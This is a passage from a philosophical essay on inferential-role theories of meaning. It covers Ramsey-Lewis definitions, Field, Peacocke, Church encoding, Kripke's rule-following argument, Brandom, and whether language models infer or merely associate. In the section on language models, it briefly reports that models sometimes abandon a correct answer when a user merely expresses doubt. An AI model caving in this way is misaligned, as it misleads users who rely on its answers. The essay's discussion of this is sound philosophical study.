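Block uses this case to challenge Fodor's argument that most concepts must be innate. Fodor reasoned that we learn a word by guessing a definition in terms we already possess. Since few words can be defined in simpler terms, he concluded that the learner must usually have a matching concept already, even concepts like MESON and ZIPPER. But if learning a word can consist in a symbol coming to function in a certain way, the learner need not already have the concept. Old theories seem to support this. In *Semantics, conceptual role* (1998),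 Block follows Thomas Kuhn in observing that a modern scientist can understand the theory of phlogiston, the substance once supposed to escape from burning things, only by learning something of how its defenders used their words, because no modern term has the role that "principle" had for them.

### Defining every role at once

Defining force by its relation to mass, and mass by its relation to force, seems circular. Frank Ramsey took the first step towards a solution in 1929, and David Lewis developed it into a method of definition around 1970. We write down everything a theory claims and divide its vocabulary into old terms, which we already understand, and new ones. We then replace each new term with a variable and put "there are" in front. Each new term names whatever fills its place in the resulting sentence.

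A toy theory about carts and springs shows how this works. The old terms include "cart", "spring" and "acceleration", and the new ones are "force" and "mass". The theory claims that the force on a cart equals its mass times its acceleration, that a cart's mass never changes, and that a spring stretched by the same amount always exerts the same force. With variables, this becomes:

There are quantities x and y such that, for every cart, x = y × acceleration, y never changes, and the same spring stretched by the same amount gives the same x.

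Force and mass can be defined together, without defining either one first, as the x and y in the law x = y × acceleration. Suppose a spring gives a red cart an acceleration of 6 metres per second squared and, when stretched equally, gives a blue cart an acceleration of 2. The force is the same in both cases, so red mass × 6 = blue mass × 2, and the blue cart has three times the mass of the red one.

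The example also shows how a role can fail to pick out one thing. If we double every x and every y, all three claims stay true, so the theory fixes only the ratios of the masses unless we add, say, that the red cart's mass is one kilogram. With the equation alone, we could give the carts any masses and then choose forces to match. Lewis required that one set of things fill the roles, or come close enough, and do so better than any other.

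Lewis applied the method to the mind by using the old terms to describe what happens to a person's senses and what the person does. A very small theory might be that there are states x, y and z such that the sight of a red breast tends to cause x, x tends to cause y, y tends to cause z, and z tends to make the person say "animal". Then x is the thought that there is a robin, y the thought that there is a bird, and z the thought that there is an animal. The theory describes x, y and z only in terms of causes. This matters because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, "inference" is itself a word about meaning, and a theory that explained meaning by inference without also explaining inference would not explain much.

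A network of thoughts can have the same problem as the carts. Suppose BIRD and FISH each lead to ANIMAL and exclude each other. These claims all remain true if we swap the two, so they don't determine which is which. Block makes a similar point about "cat" and "dog", which have the same role if we count only the inferences that seem to hold by definition. Adding connections with FEATHER and FIN helps only if something distinguishes those from each other. Either the network has to be asymmetric enough that no swap preserves it, or something outside it, such as the sight of a feather, has to distinguish the concepts.

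### Field's degrees of belief

Hartry Field's definition, from a paper of 1977, uses how confident a thinker is instead of what she infers outright. P(A|C) stands for her confidence in A on the supposition that C. Sentences A and B have the same role for her if and only if

P(A|C) = P(B|C) for every sentence C.

Suppose a cook uses "table salt" and "common salt" interchangeably but knows "sodium chloride" only as the name of some chemical. She wonders what is in an unlabelled jar, and her degrees of confidence might be as follows.

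| On the supposition that ... | "It holds table salt" | "It holds common salt" | "It holds sodium chloride" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the jar came from a kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| the jar came from a laboratory | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| the jar holds table salt | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |

One row is enough to show that "It holds sodium chloride" has a different role. The other two sentences agree in these three rows, but to have the same role they must agree for every supposition she could put into words. The last row is the strictest test. If she supposes that the jar holds table salt, she is certain on that supposition that it does, so for the roles to match she must be equally certain that it holds common salt.

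A chemist who is certain that table salt is sodium chloride will have columns for the two that agree on any supposition to which she gives some chance. The usual formula leaves P(A|C) undefined when C has no chance, so with that formula the definition would give her one role. But she has two concepts by Peacocke's test, which asks whether swapping the expressions could make a thought informative. The remedy is to treat conditional confidence as basic, so that it makes sense even for suppositions she rules out. If she supposes that every textbook is wrong and table salt is not sodium chloride, she will still expect the kitchen jar to hold table salt but will no longer expect it to hold sodium chloride.

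Field limited the comparison to sentences used by one thinker because the definition cannot set aside differences in probability that come from people's circumstances. Suppose another cook keeps sugar in most of her jars. On learning that the jar came from a kitchen, she might give a probability of only 0.4 to "It holds table salt". Her number differs from the first cook's because her kitchen is different, and it would be strange to conclude that she means something else by "table salt".

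Block also has the reservation that Field's roles are not quite causal, although he thinks Field had in mind how new evidence affects a thinker's confidence. Another is that the definition requires too many probabilities. Gilbert Harman calculated that a thinker with thirty pieces of possible evidence would need about a billion conditional probabilities, roughly the number of ways in which thirty sentences can each be true or false. Nobody reasons with that many, so the definition must describe an idealized thinker. But if we describe actual thinkers instead, we may have to include the gambler's fallacy in their concepts. Block does not decide which kind of thinker the definition should describe.

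Harman also complained that Field's thinkers never change their minds and only move from a degree of belief of, say, 0.67 to 0.52. Block replies that this is changing one's mind, for someone who thinks in degrees of belief. He suggests a better objection, which is that a person whose hypothesis has failed may think of a new one, and no rule for adjusting confidence among the sentences already on the list will supply it. This objection seems right, and it matters especially for concepts because new hypotheses often bring new concepts.

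### Peacocke's compelling transitions

Peacocke's definition is much more selective than Field's, which takes in everything that affects a thinker's confidence. Peacocke defines a concept by stating what a thinker must do to possess it. For conjunction, she must find certain inferences "primitively compelling" because of their form. *Unpacking a dog*, Fodor's review in the London Review of Books, quotes the condition, which describes conjunction as "that concept C to possess which" a thinker must find those inferences compelling in this way. C marks a place in a pattern, as x and y do in the theory of carts, so the condition can describe inferences involving C without assuming that anyone already has the concept.

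"Primitively" here means that the thinker finds the inference compelling without relying on another belief or further reasoning. A man who infers A from "A and B" only because a friend who knows logic told him that this is safe makes the right inference every time, but he does not meet Peacocke's condition. Someone who finds the step compelling only when the sentences are about football does not meet it either, because he is not responding to the form of the inference. The condition therefore concerns why a thinker makes a transition as well as which ones she makes. For a perceptual concept such as CIRCULAR, the transitions can start from an experience instead of a premise.

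Two cooks who find the same few transitions compelling can share a concept even if their other beliefs differ, which is the main advantage over Field. But Peacocke then needs a boundary around those transitions. *Posséder un concept selon Peacocke* (2001) contains the objection that there is no good way to distinguish the transitions that constitute a concept from those that depend on beliefs about the facts. It also contains a charge of circularity and doubts about whether anything in the mind is primitively compelling. The boundary is clear enough for "and" but much less clear for BIRD, where the step to "it has feathers" may feel immediate to an adult who once had to learn it. Peacocke later gave inference a smaller role. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Truly Understood* reports his claim that truth and reference play a deeper part in explaining how someone grasps a concept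 than philosophers usually suppose.

### Church encoding

Definitions in terms of confidence or compulsion presuppose a thinker. Church encoding, a technique from mathematical logic, defines the roles of symbols only by how they combine. Piantadosi and Hill offer it as a model of how neural networks might acquire logical concepts. They hold that a symbol counts as AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way. Encoding the three symbols means finding things of any kind in another system that combine with one another in the same way.

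In Alonzo Church's lambda calculus, the things are all functions. Let TRUE be the function that takes two items and returns the first, and let FALSE be the function that takes two items and returns the second. Neither has anything to do with truth so far. Now let AND p q be an abbreviation for p q p, which means "give p the two items q and p". Then:

AND TRUE FALSE = TRUE FALSE TRUE = FALSE

AND TRUE TRUE = TRUE TRUE TRUE = TRUE

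In the first line, TRUE at the front picks the first of the two items after it, which is FALSE. FALSE at the front picks the second item, so AND FALSE TRUE = FALSE TRUE FALSE = FALSE. AND FALSE FALSE also gives FALSE. These are the four lines of the truth table for "and", and they come from functions that only pick the first or second of two items.

Piantadosi has shown how a learner could use the technique to acquire structures such as numbers, lists, quantifiers and recursion without starting with any of them. A neural network would do something similar if training adjusted its weights until its internal states interacted as the symbols of logic do. Piantadosi and Hill offer this as a way to understand what learning in networks might achieve. The encoding alone does not show that any particular network has achieved it.

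The way the functions combine also doesn't determine which one is TRUE and which is FALSE. Suppose we swap the labels, so that FALSE is the function that returns the first item and TRUE is the one that returns the second. The operation p q p is unchanged, but it now gives FALSE only when both p and q are FALSE, which is the table for "or". So the same three functions can count as TRUE, FALSE and AND or as FALSE, TRUE and OR, much as BIRD and FISH could change places. To choose between these labelings, we need a further fact, such as which of the first two functions a system treats as a reason to assert a sentence.

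### Where a role begins and ends

Sellars accounted for perception and action by adding two kinds of transition to those between sentences. A language-entry transition leads, for example, from seeing a robin to "There is a robin", and a language-exit transition from "I shall duck now" to ducking. Harman likewise extends roles into perception and action. On his account, a concept is the concept RED partly because it is involved in perceiving red objects, and a concept is the concept DANGER partly because of how thoughts involving it affect what the thinker does.

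Block defines a symbol's conceptual role as those of its causes and effects that matter to reasoning, decision and the like. He compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes what cooks and diners do with herring but not the amusement herring may give to penguins. His example is the arrow in "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". The arrow means "if ... then" if, for instance, accepting this sentence together with "Felix is a cat" tends to produce "Felix is an animal", accepting it with "Felix is not an animal" tends to produce "Felix is not a cat", and the question whether Felix is an animal tends to start a search for "Felix is a cat". Block's roles are "short-arm" because they stop at the skin, whereas Harman's are "long-arm" and extend to objects in the world. Block leaves those objects to a separate account of reference, which makes his view a two-factor theory.

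The definitions therefore differ in what they count as going into a role and coming out of it.

| Definition | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for "and" | sentences that someone accepts | further sentences that the rules allow |
| Ramsey-Lewis | whatever causes the old terms describe | whatever effects the old terms describe |
| Field | a supposition | a degree of confidence |
| Peacocke | premises or experiences | a judgement that the thinker finds compelling |
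| Church encoding | other symbols | a symbol |
| Block | stimulation of the senses, and other thoughts | bodily movements, and other thoughts |
| Harman | perceived objects, and other thoughts | actions in the world, and other thoughts |

The difference between the last two rows matters when the same stimulation has different sources. For example, one woman might flinch from a red ball while another, in a perfect simulation, receives the same signals and sends the same commands to her muscles. On Block's definition, their concepts of red have the same role because nothing differs inside their bodies. On Harman's definition, the roles can differ because only the first woman is perceiving a red object. But Harman can appeal to what normally happens when someone uses the concept, so an afternoon in the simulation need not change the second woman's concept, though a lifetime there might.

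## Whether association is enough, or inference needs rules and norms

Thinking of salt may lead a person to think of pepper, and thinking that there is a robin on the lawn may lead her to think that there is a bird on the lawn. People are disposed to make both transitions, but only the second seems to have much to do with what the concepts are. A cook could lose the link between SALT and PEPPER and still have both concepts, and the link gives her no reason to believe anything about pepper. Definitions of inferential role usually take this difference for granted. Block's definition, for example, includes only the causes and effects of a symbol that matter to reasoning, which leaves open what makes a transition reasoning.

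The subject matter of two thoughts does not determine whether moving from one to the other is an inference. Psychologists use "association" for a link by which one representation simply activates another, and ROBIN and BIRD could be linked in this way. Someone might then go from ROBIN to BIRD exactly as she goes from SALT to PEPPER, without inferring anything. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) point out in *How LLMs Might Think* that associating LAWYER with UNSCRUPULOUS is not the same as judging that lawyers are unscrupulous.

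### Three accounts of inference

Boghossian (2012) argues in *What is inference?* that one belief can cause another without the thinker inferring the second from the first. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man's belief that he sees Aline makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, which leads him to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helps cause the last, but he does not infer one from the other. Even direct causation is not enough. In a habitual depressive, the thought "I am having so much fun" may directly and routinely cause the thought that there is so much suffering in the world, but the depressive does not infer the second thought from the first.

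Boghossian thinks the depressive does not take his enjoyment to support the conclusion. He therefore proposes the "Taking Condition", that a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. This would explain why a mathematician should worry on learning that her premises only make her conclusion probable, while a scientist need not, since they take their premises to give different kinds of support. It would also explain why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, since an ordinary person cannot see the axioms as supporting it without the proof.

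It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves. Boghossian imagines a boy playing hide-and-seek who sees his friend's bicycle against a tree, reasons that the friend would not have left it beside his hiding place, and concludes that the friend must be behind the hedge. If taking were a belief that the premises support the conclusion, the boy would need the concepts of premise and support, which he probably lacks. If it were another premise, he would need a further belief connecting the larger set of premises to the conclusion, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895.

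Boghossian finds it more natural to treat taking as following a rule. Someone whose rule is to answer emails immediately treats the arrival of an email as a reason to answer it. But to apply the rule she must notice that an email has arrived and conclude that the rule requires an answer, which is itself an inference. If every inference requires following a rule, nobody could make one inference without first making another. Wright (2012) agrees that making the process unconscious would not save the Taking Condition, and recommends dropping it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, also argues that we don't need the condition and that it cannot explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference. Dropping it seems reasonable given the regress, but then something else must exclude the depressive's train of thought from counting as inference.

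In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) argue that the depressive is not inferring, because his transition does not depend on the logical form of his thoughts. On their account, a thinker infers when a formal rule built into her mind takes her from one thought to another because of how the thoughts are put together. One such rule might lead from "Bertha is a brown cow" to "Bertha is a cow", and from "This is a red car" to "This is a car". The mind does not have to represent the rule, so the regress does not start. It only has to work in such a way that, barring interference, a thought of the first form produces a thought of the second.

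Inferences of this kind can be quick and unconscious. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues (2012), who showed people a statement of the form "If p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then flashed "p" for 50 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. The flash made q easier to process, but flashing "q" did not do the same for p, although the statement had mentioned both. Associations tend to work in both directions, so the result suggests that people were following a rule.

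On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, no formal rule leads from "X is a robin" to "X is a bird", because the step has the same form as the one from "X is a robin" to "X is a fish". Similarly, they hold that a thinker infers "apples are coloured" from "apples are red" only if she also has the thought that red things are coloured, so that a general rule can apply. Otherwise she has merely associated the two, perhaps after making the inference many times. This brings back the unstated premise that Sellars rejected in his discussion of rain and wet streets.

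Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow that a mind could have a fixed routine leading from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" that is neither an association nor a response to logical form. They would not call this routine inference. But a similar routine leading from robins to birds would be close to what Sellars had in mind, and a role theorist could count it as part of the role of ROBIN whatever we call it.

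On the philosopher Cameron Buckner's account, as Gottlieb and colleagues summarize it, inference is instead a refined kind of association in which a thinker classifies a situation by its similarity to earlier ones. Lions usually avoid giraffes, whose kicks can kill, but some lions in the Selous Game Reserve have learned that a giraffe in a sandy riverbed can get stuck and is then safe to attack. A lioness who has learned this treats the same animal as dangerous in one setting and as prey in another. If a storm has left slightly too little sand to trap the giraffe, and she can't see the difference, she makes a bad inference and the giraffe kicks her.

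Of the three accounts, only Buckner's clearly counts Hume's custom as inference, since custom also depends on learned resemblances and adjusts to the case at hand. Boghossian could count at most the last step, in which a thinker takes a recalled scalene triangle as a reason to reject a claim, because the recall itself merely happens to her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would exclude custom as far as it works on images, because images lack the kind of structure that formal rules require. A picture can be cut anywhere and each piece will still show part of the scene, whereas a sentence cut in the wrong places leaves meaningless fragments.

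### Plus and quus

Even if we knew which transitions were inferences, we would need to know which ones a thinker ought to make. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein an argument that her dispositions cannot settle this. Suppose that a woman has never added a number as large as 57. She now works out 68 + 57 and gets 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, "quus":

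x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

For example, 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum she has done fits both addition and quus. If she meant quus, she ought to have answered 5, and the sceptic asks what fact about her shows that she did not mean quus. She might say that she was taught to count two heaps together, but "count" could have an equally odd meaning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic concludes that no fact about her behaviour, mind or social life determines what she means.

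The problem extends beyond arithmetic. Kripke invented the word "tabair", which applies to chairs at the base of the Eiffel Tower and to tables everywhere else. A person who has never been to the Eiffel Tower has applied "table" only to things that are also tabairs. A natural answer is that she would not call a chair there a table, just as the woman doing sums was disposed to say 125 and not 5. Kripke had three main objections to this answer.

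First, *Meaning and Rule-Following* notes that a person's dispositions cover only a finite number of sums, while addition covers infinitely many. Some numbers are too long for her to read in a lifetime. Second, people have dispositions to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will say that 68 + 57 is 115. If his dispositions determine what he means, he has correctly computed some other function and never makes a mistake. Third, what someone means by "plus" should determine what she ought to answer, but a disposition determines only what she will answer.

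Defenders of dispositions reply to the first objection that ordinary dispositions are just as open-ended. A glass is fragile although nobody could strike it in all the ways that would break it. Someone who adds in columns needs to handle only 200 cases: the hundred pairs of digits, each with or without a carried one. If she is also disposed to move one column to the left and repeat the procedure, her dispositions extend to sums of any length. The sceptic can ask why this is a disposition to continue until the columns run out rather than until the millionth column. The defender has to answer that the person adding would continue if she had enough time, paper and memory, and must then say which idealizations are legitimate.

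Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account suggests a reply to the second objection. They distinguish the rules built into a mind from what the thinker is usually disposed to do, and count a transition as an error if another system, or something below the psychological level, interfered with it. Suppose a blow to the head makes an otherwise normal reasoner conclude that Bob Dylan is Jesus. The blow acts on the neurons, so we need not credit the reasoner with a strange rule that mentions blows to the head. This seems right, but the man who forgets to carry is a harder case. If he runs out of working memory, something has interfered and he has made an addition error. If he never learned to carry, nothing has interfered, and the account seems to imply that he is correctly following a different rule. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept that it may be somewhat indeterminate which rules a mind contains.

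The third objection may be weaker than it looks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke said at a 2021 seminar that he had only "hypothetical prescriptivity" in mind. On this reading, the woman ought to say 125 if she wants to use "plus" as she meant it. A defender can then say that her dispositions make "plus" mean addition, while her wish to answer truly explains why she ought to say 125. Murzi and Steinberger draw a similar distinction. If "cat" means cat, it may follow that people ought to apply it only to cats, but this "ought" results from the word's meaning and does not help determine it. The reply works only if dispositions can determine meaning, so it depends on the replies to the other two objections.

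Another response is to accept that she means addition but deny that we can explain this fact in other terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* calls this "non-reductionism" and treats it as the main alternative to dispositional accounts. Non-reductionism avoids the sceptic's conclusion, but a role theorist who adopts it can no longer claim to explain meaning in terms of inference.

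### Brandom's commitments and the parrot

If a teacher told the man who never learned to carry that 68 + 57 is 125, he would probably accept the correction rather than reply that he had been computing something else. By using "plus", he has accepted a standard that his dispositions fail to meet. Robert Brandom, a philosopher influenced by Sellars, bases his theory of meaning on standards like this.

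According to Brandom, someone who makes an assertion takes on a commitment. If she says that a ball is red, she ought also to accept that it is coloured. If someone challenges her, she can show that she is entitled to the claim by citing another she is already entitled to, such as that the ball is scarlet. Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other, as with "it is a robin" and "it is a fish". Speakers keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping". On his account, a concept's role consists in what these norms require and permit.

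This explains how the link between "robin" and "bird" differs from the link between "salt" and "pepper" without describing what happens in anyone's mind. A woman who says that there is a robin on the lawn is committed to there being a bird there, even if she immediately starts thinking about worms. Mentioning salt doesn't commit a cook to anything about pepper, even if the thought of pepper reliably follows.

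Brandom's best-known example is a parrot that says "red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot responds reliably, as a thermostat does, but on Brandom's view it lacks the concept of red, because it does not treat "that is crimson" as a reason to say "that is red", or recognise that saying "that is red" commits it to "that is coloured".

Incompatibility also lets Brandom distinguish claims that people make on the same grounds. Whenever I can properly assert that a colour sample is red, I can also properly assert that I can now make that claim. But if rational beings had never evolved, the sample could still have been red, though I could not have asserted anything. The two claims are incompatible with different things, so they have different contents.

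Brandom has probably not answered Kripke's sceptic. A community, like an individual, has done only a finite number of sums, and its habits fit endless variants of quus that diverge from addition at some larger number. Brandom avoids this difficulty by treating the standards of a practice as norms from the start, rather than as regularities in what people say. But critics including Fodor and Ernie Lepore object that we can hardly describe people as making and assessing commitments without already describing them as having thoughts with content. The objection seems fair. Brandom shows how a conceptual role differs from a habit, but he has more trouble showing how meaning could arise from anything simpler.

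### Do language models only associate?

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models think at all, they probably think only by association. They do not try to show that models think, but they reject one argument against it, that a thinker must be mostly rational. They hold that bad inferences are still inferences, so an irrational model would still be a thinker.

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's argument depends on how a transition from one thought to another can change. If you learned that bananas were really red and that you had been the victim of an elaborate prank, they observe, you would no longer infer that something is yellow from the fact that it is a banana. Associations are less responsive to evidence. A person who was sick after eating lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, may still feel sick at the smell after learning that someone had poisoned it. On the traditional view in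 psychology, only two procedures weaken an association. In extinction, the learner repeatedly meets one item without the other, such as a bell without food. In counterconditioning, the item acquires the opposite value, as when a shock collar discourages a dog from leaving the yard. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that a transition is probably associative if only these procedures, and not reasons, directly change it.

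They apply this test to four ways of changing a model's behaviour. The first is further training. In their example, a model that has learned only the sentence "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" continues "sleep" with "furiously". After training on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, it continues with "peacefully". They classify this change as extinction. The second is training on people's ratings, which they classify as counterconditioning because low scores discourage answers such as "that's a stupid question". The third is adjusting a setting to make the choice of tokens more random. This also changes the output, but they do not count it as a direct change to any particular transition. The fourth is telling the model something in conversation.

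How a thinker learned a transition does not show what kind of transition it is. A teacher who marks a pupil's sums right or wrong also works by encouragement and discouragement, but the pupil may learn a rule for carrying. The argument therefore depends on the claim that only extinction and counterconditioning can directly change a model's transitions, which in turn depends on what happens in conversation.

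Suppose a model calls Baltimore the capital of Texas, then withdraws the answer when a user says that Baltimore is not in Texas. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that the user has given a good reason, but deny that it can be the model's reason for changing its answer. They argue that a thinker must believe something to act on it as a reason, and that any beliefs a model has are in its weights. Since the weights do not change during a conversation, they conclude that the model cannot have acquired the belief that Baltimore is not in Texas.

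This conclusion seems premature. Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count momentary judgements as thoughts, along with standing beliefs, and a message changes a model's activations even though it doesn't change the weights. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting beliefs but can still follow a short argument and give up a conclusion when someone points out a counterexample. It would be strange to say that she inferred nothing just because she will forget the argument within ten minutes.

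Their classification of conversation also raises a difficulty, because they concede that it does not look like extinction or counterconditioning. If conversation directly changes a model's transitions, then those two procedures are not the only ones that do, whether or not the change is rational. To keep their premise, they must deny that conversation changes the transitions. In one sense this is true, since the same model may make the same mistake about Baltimore in a new conversation. But they define changing a transition as breaking the tendency to go from one thought to another, and that tendency may be gone for the rest of the first conversation.

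In their example of learning within a conversation, a prompt pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, then gives 4. The model answers 9, which fits the rule y = 2x + 1, although the prompt never paired 4 with 9. If the user then explains that a faulty instrument recorded the second number in each pair as one too low, the answer should become 10, and current models make revisions like this easily. Extinction takes repetition, but here a single sentence changes the answer by the right amount.

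Models sometimes abandon a correct answer when a user merely expresses doubt, so revising an answer does not always show that a thinker has responded to a reason. A model would give better evidence if it revised its conclusion when given a relevant reason, resisted an irrelevant one put just as forcefully, and also changed whatever else depended on the conclusion. For example, if it learns that the "bird" in a story was really a bat, it should withdraw the claim that the animal has feathers but not the claim that it can fly. If someone objects that the new sentence merely activated different associations, the same could be said of the person who learns about the banana prank, and the test would no longer separate inference from association in people.

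Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, bases a similar scepticism on how models work. Training makes a model's probabilities for the next token match regularities in its data, with no guarantee that they respect logic. Højer suggests measuring how closely a model conforms to a rule such as modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q". If y follows from x by the rule, the model should satisfy

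probability of y given x ≥ 1 − δ,

where a smaller δ means closer conformity, and this should remain true when we reword x without changing its logic. The measure is useful, but a δ above zero does not show that a model lacks the rule, since Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum allow for errors in a mind that has it. Nor does training on regularities exclude the possibility that a model learned a rule as a way of predicting them. Gottlieb and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2024 in which models showed little sign of the structured representations that formal rules require, but those models were much weaker than current ones. On Buckner's account, moreover, a model could make inferences even if all its transitions were associative.

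### Can a model be committed to anything?

Brandom's theory suggests a different reason to deny that models infer. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that people supply all the norms in a conversation with a language model. They decide whether its output is correct and bear the consequences of relying on it, while the model undertakes no commitments. For Fenoglio, being committed means having a position in a practice whose members can challenge one another, impose sanctions and withdraw entitlements. Since commitment depends on the model's position and not on its abilities, no improvement in its behaviour could show that it had commitments. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

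In the system Allen presents in *Elenchus* (2026), a human expert states commitments and denials about a subject, and a language model looks for incompatible combinations. The expert then withdraws a claim, refines it or disputes the objection. Only the incompatibilities that the expert accepts enter the final record. In a test on a standard vocabulary for describing where data comes from, one session revealed tensions that matched documented decisions by the vocabulary's designers. The model has no commitments of its own, but it does much of the work of tracking the expert's. In a passage that Boghossian quotes, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2007 that robots cannot reason because they cannot ask themselves whether propositions are consistent. Allen's model at least raises such questions in words, though the expert decides the answers.

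Unlike Brandom's parrot, a language model can call something red because it is crimson, accept that it is coloured, and deny that it is green. If it still lacks commitments, the reason must be its social position, which the parrot example does not address. Social position does bear on responsibility. If an airline's automated assistant promises a refund, the passenger will hold the airline to the promise, not the model. But this does not show that the model fails to understand the promise, since a press secretary can understand her own statements even though they commit a government.

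A follower of Brandom can reply that the press secretary has commitments of her own outside her job, while a model has none. On this view, however, people could give a model the concept BIRD by changing how they treated it, without changing anything inside it. Block could not accept this, because the roles in his theory do not extend beyond the thinker's body.

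## Which inferences matter, and whether two thinkers can share a concept

A zoologist who learns that an animal is a bird infers that it has a four-chambered heart and descends from dinosaurs. A four-year-old infers neither and may deny that penguins are birds. We would ordinarily say that both have the concept BIRD and that the child is wrong about penguins. An inferential-role theorist has trouble saying this because she must first explain which of their inferences matter to the concept, and no explanation is generally accepted.

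### The dilemma

The difficulty can be set out in steps.

1. The content of BIRD depends, at least partly, on the inferences that a thinker is disposed to make with it.
2. The zoologist and the child are disposed to make different inferences with it.
3. If every inference counts, they have different concepts.
4. If only some inferences count, some principle must separate those from the rest.
5. The traditional principle is that only "analytic" inferences count, meaning those that are good solely because of what the words in them mean. Other inferences are "synthetic", because they also depend on how the world is.
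6. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that there is no principled distinction between the analytic and the synthetic.
7. So unless another principle can do the job, either the zoologist and the child do not share BIRD, or its content is not its inferential role.

Some philosophers accept that every inference matters. Gilbert Harman, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism*, wrote that what our words mean "depends on everything we believe". This is the strongest form of holism, and it has strange consequences. When the child says that penguins are not birds and the zoologist says that they are, they do not contradict each other, because "birds" has a different content for each. If the child later accepts that penguins are birds, she has swapped one concept for another rather than changed her mind. Their concepts of EGG differ too, since the role of EGG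 includes its links to BIRD. Fodor and Lepore, in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, describe a slippery slope that ends with no two people ever sharing a belief. Brandom, himself a holist, raises the same worry about science. If Ernest Rutherford's different theory gave "electron" a different meaning, a physicist today could not disagree with him about whether electrons have fixed orbits.

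Quine had two main complaints about analyticity. First, philosophers explain it in terms of sameness of meaning, and then explain sameness of meaning in terms of analyticity or necessity, which is circular. Second, no statement is immune to revision in the light of experience. For example, "Atoms are indivisible" once looked true by definition, since "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". When physicists split what they had been calling atoms, they gave up the definition rather than conclude that those things weren't atoms.

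The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Quine's target was a demanding kind of analyticity, on which an analytic statement has no factual content and can be known without experience. An inference might help determine what a word means now even if scientists could one day abandon that inference. The article also gives an argument that every theory of meaning needs some analyticity. If "bachelor" and "unmarried man" are synonyms, we can turn "All bachelors are unmarried men" into the logical truth "All unmarried men are unmarried men", which makes it analytic. So if nothing is analytic, no two expressions are synonyms, and if there are no facts about synonymy, there are none about meaning. The last step seems too quick, because someone could hold that words have meanings but doubt that any two words have exactly the same one.

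Fodor and Lepore admit that the slide from "some" to "all" is a doubtful argument. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, but it does not follow that everybody is bald. Quine's objection, however, was that nobody had explained what the boundary was between, not that it was vague. A role theorist who says only that the important inferences shade gradually into the unimportant ones has not answered him.

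### Experts who reject the obvious

If any inferences are compulsory for a concept, nobody who has the concept could reject them. Timothy Williamson argues that no inferences meet this condition. He takes any sentence or inference that everyone who understands a word must supposedly accept, and imagines an expert who rejects it on theoretical grounds, which may be bad. As Murzi and Steinberger explain, the expert still understands the word by any ordinary standard.

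In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Williamson describes two characters who do not accept the sentence "Every vixen is a vixen", a more extreme example than the obvious "Every vixen is a female fox". Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" is true only if there is at least one F. He has also come to believe, after reading too many conspiracy theories, that foxes do not exist, so he thinks the sentence is false. Stephen believes that a sentence about a borderline case is neither true nor false. He also believes that some ancestors of modern foxes were borderline vixens, and concludes that the sentence is not quite true. Both men talk about foxes and use "every" much as other people do, so it would be odd to tell them that they do not know what the words mean.

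In the case of "if", no invention is necessary. The inference that seems compulsory is modus ponens, but the logician Vann McGee argued in 1985 that it sometimes fails. Shortly before the American presidential election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. A well-informed person could believe both of these:

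If a Republican wins, then if Reagan does not win, Anderson will.

A Republican will win.

Modus ponens leads to "If Reagan does not win, Anderson will", which such a person would reject, because Carter was much more likely than Anderson to win if Reagan lost. Logicians still dispute the example. But McGee is an expert on conditionals, so even if he is wrong about modus ponens, it is not because he fails to understand "if".

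Boghossian replies that McGee understands "if" but means something different by it. Murzi and Steinberger find this kind of reply attractive when it is applied to experts. An intuitionist logician, who refuses to accept every sentence of the form "A or not A", deliberately uses "not" by different rules from a classical logician, so it seems reasonable to say that they mean different things by it. But Murzi and Steinberger acknowledge that, on this view, two logicians who seem to disagree about a law of logic actually disagree about how to interpret "not" and "or" in English. In McGee's case, the reply's implications seem unacceptable. He offered a counterexample to a rule about the "if" that other people use, and if he meant something else by the word, his example would not count against that rule.

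Williamson's cases show that no single inference is required for having a concept, but they do not show that someone could reject all the inferences and still have it. Peter rejects one sentence, for a reason he can state, and still makes almost every other inference that people make with "vixen". The cases also concern what a person needs to understand a word, so a role theorist could still hold that inferences determine what the word means in a community, even if any one member can depart from them.

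### A core, a cluster, or a community

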